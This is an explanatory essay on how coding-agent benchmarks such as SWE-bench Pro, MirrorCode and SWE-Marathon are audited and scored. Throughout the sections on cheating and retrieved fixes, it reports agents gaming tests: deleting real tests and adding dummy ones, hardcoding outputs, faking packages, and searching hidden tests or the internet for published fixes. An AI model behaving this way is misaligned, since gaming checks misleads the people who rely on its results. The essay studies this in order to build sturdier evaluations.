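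Cost is easier to add because every run has a cost. Among the six tied Terminal-Bench agents with recorded usage, median tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues want leaderboards to show cost separately, because a combined score would mostly rank agents by cost.

### Audit trails

Better scoring can't help if the tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). In July, it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026). Ganhotra complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI did not identify the broken tasks, so nobody else can exclude them and recalculate the scores.

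Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its designers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for those. Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for their internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or include results for other companies' models.

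Part of this audit can be automated. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that searches hidden tests for names, file locations and exact messages missing from the task description. An agent might write a correct function but fail because the test calls it by a different name. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of software development tasks, 25 of the 98 tasks had at least one test that depended on a name or location the agent could not infer. The parts of the code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it.

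Ding released corrected lists of tests and additions to the task descriptions, which other evaluators can use immediately. Removing the faulty tests changed scores within individual projects but barely affected the overall ranking. In this case, the flaw made the scores a poor measure of what agents could do but had little effect on comparisons between them. The error still matters because the faulty tests favoured agents that reproduced names from the original project, which a model may have memorised.

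An audit trail documents defects but doesn't remove them, and many people will look only at the headline number. Auditors can also miss defects, as the programmers who checked SWE-bench Verified did. And an audit of the tasks can't prove that a model never trained on them.

### Fresh and private tasks

Designers can reduce contamination by writing new tasks or keeping existing ones secret. SWE-bench-Live, for example, collects problems that appeared after the latest models' training data ended. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that models score far lower on it than on the original SWE-bench and treats the gap as a possible sign of contamination. The newer tasks might also be harder, so the gap alone doesn't show how much of the original score came from memory.

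Refreshing a suite makes it harder to compare agents over time, because this year's agents attempt different problems from last year's. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the baselines and reference results fixed and running a few older agents on the new tasks. They tested this by treating half of ALE-Bench as an old version and a harder half as its replacement. With only three older agents connecting the halves, the results came within one to three points of the accuracy of rerunning every old model. That is a small loss of accuracy for a continuous record, although developers sometimes withdraw old models, which would make them impossible to rerun.

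Private tasks don't have to change so often, but outsiders can't inspect them. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 held-out tasks modelled on an existing benchmark, ProgramBench, with extra checks for duplicated tests, faulty environments and loopholes. Vetto acknowledges that models may have seen some of the underlying programs in training, since the programs come from public repositories. Readers also have to trust the company's account of the checks. An independent auditor could inspect private tasks without publishing them, which would meet part of Ganhotra's demand, but most readers would still have to trust the auditor.

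Neither approach stops agents from looking for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, especially on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the real fix, then the stored data behind that history, and then the rest of the computer for newer code or hidden tests. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where such searches had worked. If that is right, designers have to block these searches in every new suite, even if its tasks are new.

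### Reading the logs of test suites

Supporters of test suites can also adopt the most useful practice of open-world evaluators, which is reading the logs. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a language model to search the logs from several benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. Some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark and found its answers. Others had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In a test of airline customer service, agents charged flights to the wrong credit card. That mistake could do far more damage than leaving a task unfinished, though both would count as failures.

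The logs also contained evidence that scores were too low. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles may not have caused every failure, but Kapoor and colleagues say this kind of problem makes benchmarks understate ability. On another benchmark, the researchers discovered that the scaffold's built-in examples included real test tasks, so they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

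Evaluators can measure how much a shortcut raises scores by running the same tasks with and without it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) presents five such comparisons, in which the shortcut raised scores by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had already confirmed a weakness in each case, so the results show how bad the problem can be but not how common it is.

Automated log reading can miss cheating too. Checking a sample of flagged runs shows how often the flags are correct, but not how many shortcuts the model judge missed. Agents may also cheat in ways nobody thought to look for. The project did publish its logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so other researchers can search them for behaviour the original team overlooked.

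Even with all these repairs, a test suite may still be a sound measure of only a narrow skill. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* tested several models, including some trained on records of agents solving SWE-bench tasks, on a new set of problems built around Django, a Python framework for websites. The models' rankings on the standard benchmarks often did not hold on the new problems. Clean tests and careful statistics can't make up for omitting most of what programmers do, so designers would have to add other kinds of work, including much larger projects such as those in MirrorCode, in which agents recreate whole programs.

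## The middle position: very large tasks with automatic checks

Some benchmark designers agree that one-hour bug fixes miss much of what programmers do, but want to keep automatic scoring. They set tasks that would take a human expert weeks and score every agent with the same hidden tests. But someone has to define a correct result in advance, and for a program with thousands of lines of code, that could take nearly as long as writing it. MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, avoids this problem by having agents recreate existing programs. The correct result is whatever the original program does. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes ProgramBench, which uses the same idea and gives agents a compiled program and its documentation.

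### How MirrorCode works

In a MirrorCode task, the agent has to write its own version of an existing program from scratch, without seeing the source code. The original is a command-line program, which takes typed commands and prints text in reply. The agent can run it with any input and study the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. The evaluators choose the programming language for the new version.

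Suppose the program sorts the rows of a table. The agent might run it on a table with two identical rows, on an empty table and on a file that doesn't exist, note what it prints each time, and write code that does the same. Epoch AI points out that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program instead of translating the original piece by piece. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, suspects that the ability to find out how an unfamiliar program behaves is more important than the coding.

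Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original program's test suite and some from real-world data, and generated others with help from language models. A test passes only if the agent's version prints exactly the same text as the original, including anything in the error stream. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden. If it could see them all, it could pass by storing the expected outputs in a table, without implementing anything. Epoch AI also moves the agent's code to a separate sandbox before scoring it, so the agent can't tamper with the scoring from its own working environment. The sandbox doesn't contain the original program, so code that secretly passes its input to the original will fail. When the researchers explicitly told agents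 to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold. This is good evidence that there are no easy loopholes, though a stronger agent might find one that these agents missed.

### Programs, languages and budgets

The 25 programs include Unix utilities, tools for storing and querying data, bioinformatics software, interpreters (programs that run code), code analysers, and cryptography and compression tools. Epoch AI sorts them into small, medium and large. Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, has about 61,000 lines of code. But line counts are at best a rough guide to difficulty, since Clark gives 87,000 lines for `qsv_select`, which only selects and reorders a table's columns.

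The programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI therefore screened for signs that models had memorised it. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped. The pattern supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it, because a famous program may be both more thoroughly memorised and harder to rebuild, and a model that can't reproduce a program's code may still have learned how such programs are usually organised.

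Changing the programming language is another partial check. In the June paper, agents worked in up to six languages. The current leaderboard generally uses Go, which is common in training data, and Ada, which is much rarer. A model that remembers a program's Go code can't simply copy it when the task calls for Ada, though knowing the design would still help. The leaderboard's single score averages the two languages, so it doesn't show how much harder agents find Ada.

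Budgets are also much larger than usual. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The leaderboard now limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens, which would have stopped that run well before it finished.

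### Rebuilding gotree

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for reading and editing phylogenetic trees, branching diagrams that show how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

At 40 hours a week, that estimate is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was between six and 49 times as fast. The range is wide because the estimate is a judgement. It is also for an engineer working without AI and, presumably, without much knowledge of gotree. The people who wrote gotree might be considerably faster.

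The best attempts at the new version passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if every test passes, so gotree remains unsolved, and these attempts get the same score as a program that doesn't run at all. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which is reasonable because a biologist who never edits dates would not notice the difference.

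The tests also can't reveal flaws inside the code. Two programs can print identical text even if one has a clear structure and the other repeats the same instructions in 40 places. Both would get full marks, although the second would be harder to extend or repair.

### Results from April to the current leaderboard

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced a preview on 10 April under the heading "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Its main result, according to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, was that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit.

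The full release followed in June. Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (26 June 2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

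Seventeen of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run by some model, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. They also did badly on part of a mathematics package and on a library for authenticating email. Even failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests.

The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the "large" group, but according to the paper, as Clark quotes it, Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, which is bigger than gotree. The two accounts may rest on different thresholds, as they did for gotree, or Epoch AI may not class pkl as large.

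Epoch AI has since set up a regularly updated leaderboard and describes the benchmark as "not fully solved". The leaderboard drops the small programs, which makes it harder, but it gives agents ten times as many tokens for medium-sized programs. Each agent makes three attempts at each of 15 programs in each of two languages, for a total of 90 runs. Leaderboard scores can't be compared with the June figures, so a model that scores 56% on the leaderboard has not necessarily matched Opus 4.7's June result.

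### SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon, which Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) released in June, covers a wider range of work, including projects with no original to copy, and uses several kinds of automatic check. Of its 20 tasks, eight involve rebuilding or extending existing software, five involve building working imitations of products such as Slack and Excel, five are machine-learning engineering, and two are optimisation problems. One task is to build a C compiler, as in Carlini's one-off demonstration, but in a form that other groups can repeat. The check compares the compiler's behaviour with that of gcc, a standard compiler, on about 900 programs.

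The designers estimate that the tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. Agents had between two and ten hours, depending on the task, and were not told the limit. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at every task, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination passed more than 30%. The models dated from the first half of 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result is weak evidence of what today's agents can do.

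Runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the median was 7.6 million and one run used 877 million. Token counts are a poor measure of how much work the agents did. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest came from the scaffold resending the record of the run so far at each step. With GPT-5.5, the median run used 0.4 million tokens in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another. Runs that used more tokens didn't do better either. When the researchers ranked the runs within each task by token use, the top 20% passed 8.3% of the time and the bottom 20% passed 11.3%.

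The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs from ten of the tasks by cause of failure. In 42% of them the agent had submitted broken or wrong code, and in 31% it had run out of time. In others the agent had cheated, stopped early or relied on inadequate tests of its own. In one attempt at the compiler, Opus 4.7 submitted its work after passing 778 of the 780 visible tests, although the task required passing all of them. Some agents got stuck in loops, and one repeated an identical action 877 times in a row. The labels come from a single model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the individual examples.

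### Attempts to cheat

A long run gives an agent more time to look for weaknesses in the scoring. Desai and colleagues used a model judge to review the log, code and test results from each of 1,300 runs. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards reward hacking, such as probing the hidden tests or drafting a way to bypass them. In 132 runs (10.2%), the final submission contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the tests, but none of these submissions received a passing score.

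GPT-5.5 submitted such a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Cheating used 5% to 45% as many tokens as an honest attempt at the same task. The table shows four of the methods and how the designers stopped them.

| Task | What agents tried | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many machines, in Rust | Erase the real tests while the program was being built and add 3,005 dummy tests, just over the 3,000 passes required | The scorer checks that the tests and build tools are unaltered |
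| Write a decompressor for the Zstandard format | Pass the work to the existing Zstandard library | The scorer removes ordinary access to the library and rejects programs that link to it |
| Write fast code for an operation in AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model | Return stored answers without repeating the calculation | The scorer supplies fresh inputs |
| Extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers | Recognise the invalid programs in the visible tests and reject only those | The scorer rebuilds the tests from the official specification |

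Before accepting a task, the designers also confirmed that a human-written solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They then had other agents search for ways to cheat, and fixed 12 loopholes before release. Six tasks run without internet access so that agents can't download a solution, but that wouldn't have stopped the methods in the table, which needed only files on the agent's own machine.

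The defences worked against every bypass the researchers identified. Desai and colleagues still treat 10.2% as a lower limit, because an agent that fits its code to the visible tests may leave nothing suspicious in its log.

Their paper also describes MirrorCode as having no protection against reward hacking, which no longer seems fair. It cites the April preview, but Epoch AI's current description includes hidden tests, separate scoring and a deliberate attempt to make agents cheat. MirrorCode has less to protect in one respect, because it only compares text, while SWE-Marathon has to protect a different set of tests, tools and services for each task.

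### Few tasks, wide margins

Automatic scoring lets researchers repeat a large project without paying experts to grade each result, but running the agents is still expensive. Desai and colleagues say that testing agents on all of SWE-Marathon, with five attempts per task, costs tens of thousands of dollars. They recommend the full test for occasional evaluation, not for checking each small change to an agent.

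The cost limits the number of tasks, which limits the precision of the scores. SWE-Marathon runs each combination of model and scaffold 100 times, with five attempts at each of 20 tasks. If 30% of the runs pass, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, but it treats the five attempts at each task as independent. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 10 points.

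MirrorCode has a similar problem, since the 12-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in June is equivalent to only three programs out of 25. A different choice of programs could change the gap considerably. These benchmarks can show clear progress from one year to the next, but they are much less useful for choosing between two leading agents with similar scores.

### What an answer key leaves out

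MirrorCode tasks are long but not open-ended, because an existing program provides an unusually exact specification. The agent doesn't have to decide what to build. Somebody has already chosen which commands gotree should have and what it should do with a damaged file, and the agent only has to discover those choices. If the original prints a confusing error message and the agent's version prints a clearer one, the test fails. The agent also has to reproduce any bug in the original that affects a test.

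A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can build them one small piece at a time. Gotree, with its 40-odd commands, partly fits that description. The objection is less convincing for an interpreter, where the choice of how to represent values affects nearly every other part. In a reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone evidently from METR conceded that MirrorCode was less representative than METR's existing tasks and that models had partly saturated it during development.

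MirrorCode also doesn't measure design judgement, because it checks only the output. Other benchmarks suggest that leaving out design can change which model looks best. Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI, gives one score for working solutions and another for solutions that also meet a design standard. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of the tasks, but only 15.9% also met the design standard. Claude Fable 5 had fewer working solutions, at 46.5%, but 29.1% met both standards. The design score depends on what its makers consider good taste, so it is less objective than a comparison of output.

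Another benchmark on Snorkel AI's site measures how code deteriorates as agents keep adding to it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting, had nearly equal solve rates on one measure, 32.1% and 31.6%, but Sol's verbosity score was more than twice Astra's. Someone maintaining the code might care more about that difference than about half a percentage point in the solve rate.

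SWE-Marathon covers a little of what MirrorCode omits. For some of the imitation products, a second agent opens the finished application in a browser and tries to use it, and a separate judge scores the evidence against a list of criteria. One Slack imitation passed all its technical tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window to the rest of the application. MirrorCode's method would miss a fault like that unless it changed the printed output. The agent being tested still doesn't choose the product, however. The Excel task, for example, specifies about 75 formula functions, along with pivot tables, file formats and shared editing.

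MirrorCode gives no credit for novel solutions either. An agent could invent a better way to process trees and receive the same score as one that used a textbook method. SWE-Marathon's optimisation tasks leave more room for invention because they set a target and accept any legitimate way of reaching it. In a separate series of trials on one of the machine-learning tasks, GPT-5.5 cut the running time of a robot-control model from 65.9 to 6.1 milliseconds. Most of the gain came from CUDA graph replay, an established technique for reducing delays on graphics processors. That is useful engineering, but the running time alone wouldn't show whether the method was new.

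Some valuable work resembles the tasks in MirrorCode. Companies often need to move an old program to another language without changing what it does, and they can check the new version against the old one. Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), rejects the idea that having a program to compare against makes such a rewrite unimpressive. He describes a million lines of AI-written code that, after months of refinement, now run on millions of developers' machines. But Dix makes his claim about what AI can do on the condition that "you can build a verification system and give proper direction". The old program supplies much of both in a rewrite, whereas people building a new product have to provide the direction and decide what the tests should check. Neither MirrorCode nor SWE-Marathon measures how well an agent could do that for them.

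## Whether test-suite scores reflect ability or flaws in the tests

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because of audits in which engineers found many tasks whose hidden tests reject correct work and others whose tests accept incomplete work. Other researchers found that agents had copied published fixes. The first problem lowers scores and the other two raise them, so a score can look plausible even when it is badly wrong.

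### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI published the first audit in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

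That figure applies only to hard tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the suite. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Tests that reject correct work are probably rarer among those tasks, because o3 kept passing their tests, but tests that accept wrong work could be at least as common.

In the same audit, OpenAI looked for signs that models had memorised the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to try to draw out details they could only have seen in training. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled another fix from a fragment of the bug report. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so these examples prove contamination but not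 how much it raised scores.

The July audit covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the suite. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter let through, so both figures omit any flaws it missed.

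OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test in its index in June, Codex overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But Pro's developer, Scale AI, has since repaired or removed more tasks than OpenAI called broken.

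### Four kinds of flaw

Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention. One task in Verified is to fix pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignored some information about data types. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. An agent can correct the diagrams and still fail because it chose another name.

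Underspecified prompts omit some of the work that the tests check. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three faults in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A misleading prompt contradicts the tests. In a Pro task about formatting a table of contents, the instructions show one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests expect two. An agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

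Low-coverage tests check too little of what a task requires. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from fetching them again. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three flaws usually lower them. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, found another flaw that raises scores. Some instructions gave away the solution, for example by naming the exact block of code to change.

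### What an 80.3% score implies

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least 10.3 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. That is about 75 of the 219 broken tasks. This minimum depends on which estimate of the share of broken tasks is right.

| Estimate | Share of tasks broken | Most points available from sound tasks | Fewest points from broken tasks |
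|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI's summary | 30% | 70.0 | 10.3 |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9 | 14.4 |

The true number of points from broken tasks is probably higher, because a model is unlikely to solve every sound task. By OpenAI's summary estimate, if it solved 90% of the sound tasks, 17.3 points would have to come from broken ones.

Some of these points are easy to explain, since a task with low-coverage tests counts as broken but is easier to pass than it should be. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, the remaining 3.6 to 5.0 points would have to come from tasks with other flaws, most of which make a correct solution likely to fail.

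A model can pass an overly strict test legitimately, by picking the expected name or message because it is the natural choice or by working it out from the surrounding code. It can also pass by remembering the original fix. One Django task requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 points on the full suite. The score alone is not enough to tell how many of those solutions came from memory. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer.

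### Errors in both directions

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how much strict tests lower scores. They prompted two language models to imagine competent developers who had read the task but not the tests or the original fix, and to judge whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine.

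It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The top 30 agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the tests are unfair. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the tests' strict requirements and rescored 2,186 patches that had failed. With the relaxed tests, 61% passed, which would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each agent's total, or up to 12 percentage points.

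Some of these patches may have passed only because the new tests were too lenient. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks also passed. So the 12-point figure is better treated as an upper estimate for these agents.

Weak tests may distort scores just as much in the other direction. Aggarwal and Hu cite earlier work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents. Their own figures imply that these agents averaged about 75% on Verified, so losing a fifth of their passes would lower their average by about 15 points. The two corrections roughly cancel out, although stronger tests can also be too strict. An average score may therefore be about right even if many individual results are wrong. Comparisons between two agents could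 still be misleading, because the errors may not affect both equally.

### Looking up the published fix

An agent with internet access can search for the answers to SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks during the test, because the tasks come from open-source projects that have already fixed the bugs. This is possible even though Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), called the benchmark "contamination-resistant".

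In June 2026, Cursor published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis of how often this happens. Cursor sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, and promotes its own private benchmark. Jain had an AI agent read the logs of 731 Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling it which runs had passed. The agent concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

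In 57% of runs, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file online and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it found the future fix in the project history included with the task. One agent found a web page containing the hidden tests and the original fix.

Cursor then removed the project history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop, which makes it less likely that commercial interest shaped the result.

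Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's score, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but it lost only 14.1 points when Cursor restricted access to them. If the restrictions had no other effect, the model could solve about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved fixes without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they don't name. It had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of them after they blocked the site.

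Even so, access to the answers changed comparisons between models. Jain also tested several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related suite covering more programming languages.

| Model | Score with normal access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

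With normal access, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by nearly 15 points, but the restrictions cut its lead to six points. More than half of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 therefore came from access that let the models find existing fixes. Composer fell from second place in this group to last under the restrictions.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that publishes model scores, also collected logs of agents searching project histories and the internet for fixes. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the histories and blocked GitHub. How often agents search for fixes varies a great deal. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted sites that host code in only 5% of its runs. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the instructions told the model to work without stopping.

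When an open-source project has already fixed a bug, a sensible programmer will look up the fix and use it. But a new bug in a company's private code has no published fix, so a score that depends on finding one is weak evidence of how the agent would handle such a bug. Jain suggests that evaluators decide which behaviour they want to measure and give agents access accordingly.

### Whether a suite can be repaired

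Repairing SWE-bench Pro is one way to test whether these flaws can be avoided in a fixed test suite. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks. They used AI agents to look for defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the results. They removed 89 tasks and repaired 391 others, leaving 642 in the new version.

Their main rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that the human fix added and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The engineers did not loosen any tests to match the instructions. If the tests were faulty, they usually discarded the task.

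Dan and colleagues changed or removed 66% of the tasks, but that figure is not an estimate of how many were broken. Many of the repairs affected only the grading files, such as the scripts that choose which tests to run, and 15 rewrote instructions without fixing any defect. The team's final two agentic audits flagged 200 tasks, some of them wrongly.

They also blocked all network access except to the model itself and scored each patch on a fresh copy of the project. Some agents that couldn't download a software package had made a fake version of it outside their patch, so their work passed in their original sandbox but failed in the fresh copy.

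Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, failing only four. Every task was solved by at least one of the tested systems, so none is impossible. In a sample of 27 tasks with rewritten instructions, no agent setup had solved 18 of them before the repair. One of these 18 required a list of the applications on a Mac. The agents reported an application as `Sample.app`, which was consistent with the instructions, but the test expected `Sample`. After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tested solved the task.

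Most of the difficulty that remained in Pro for the strongest models therefore seems to have come from its flaws. The repaired suite is more trustworthy but nearly saturated. The top two systems scored 99.4% and 99.1%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The suite still separates weaker models, which scored as low as 87.2%, and a subset of 51 hard tasks separates them further, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

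The 99.4% isn't a pure measure of ability either. The projects and their fixes are older than the models, so the models may have seen the fixes in training, and blocking the internet doesn't remove what they learned. The clearer instructions also make some tasks easier than they would be in ordinary work.

This evidence is damaging for suites that researchers assemble from public repositories without much checking, but it is a much weaker argument against fixed suites in general. OpenAI attributes the flaws to how designers collect the tasks. Programmers write bug reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to confirm one particular change, so neither was meant to serve as a self-contained exam.

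Ding, whose program searches tests for unstated names and messages, found the problem in a third or more of the tasks where the instructions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but in almost none where designers had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. Screening does not always remove the problem, since human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified and Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 23% of it. However, their definition of strictness is broader than Ding's and includes behaviour as well as missing names.

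OpenAI concluded that the field needs new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, but it did not call for abandoning fixed suites. Some companies have started to build such benchmarks. Specific Labs licensed private code from companies for the benchmark it presents in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), on which the best agent solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and until someone audits it, the low score could reflect hard tasks, flawed tests or both.

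### What fair instructions give away

Writing fairer instructions creates another problem. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The result passed a set of simple tests but let users add and modify files outside the project folder, a serious security fault that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

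By the usual standards, a test for the fault would be overly strict, because it would penalise the agent for missing a requirement that wasn't in the instructions. Designers could add the requirement, but if they did this for every risk and unusual case, the task would mainly measure whether an agent can follow detailed instructions. An agent that replaces a developer has to think of such requirements itself. When jonathanpgabor gave the task to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, it still allowed access outside the folder in 75% of runs.

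Some SWE-bench Pro tasks come with very detailed instructions. Snorkel AI reproduces one that asks the agent to add Google Books as a data source for a library catalogue. It is 6,008 characters long and names the files to edit, the functions to create and the inputs each function should accept. A programmer at a company would usually make many of those decisions. An agent that passes has shown that it can carry out someone else's design, which is useful but only part of a programmer's job.

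The argument is strongest for decisions that a good developer should get right without help. For example, most competent developers would recognise the need to protect files outside the project folder. The argument is much weaker for arbitrary details. Whether an agent guesses the name `get_annotation` or puts two spaces at the start of a line shows nothing about its judgement, so designers lose little by stating these details or removing them from the tests.

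Aggarwal and Hu's question to their judges allows for this difference. A test for an unstated requirement is fair if every competent developer would meet that requirement. But it is hard to get people to agree on what every competent developer would do. One reader of jonathanpgabor's post argued that a reasonable developer might leave the protection out of a first version, and that agents might do better if the instructions said the program was for real customers. Experts could settle some of these cases by attempting the task without seeing the tests, much as the engineers did for SWE-bench Pro.

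Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI's benchmark, words its feature requests like ordinary messages between colleagues. Its example request has 639 characters and no names from the code. An AI agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, following procedures that experts designed, so the agent being tested can choose its own function names and still pass. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) instead grades solutions against criteria that open-source maintainers helped to develop, covering both design and correctness.

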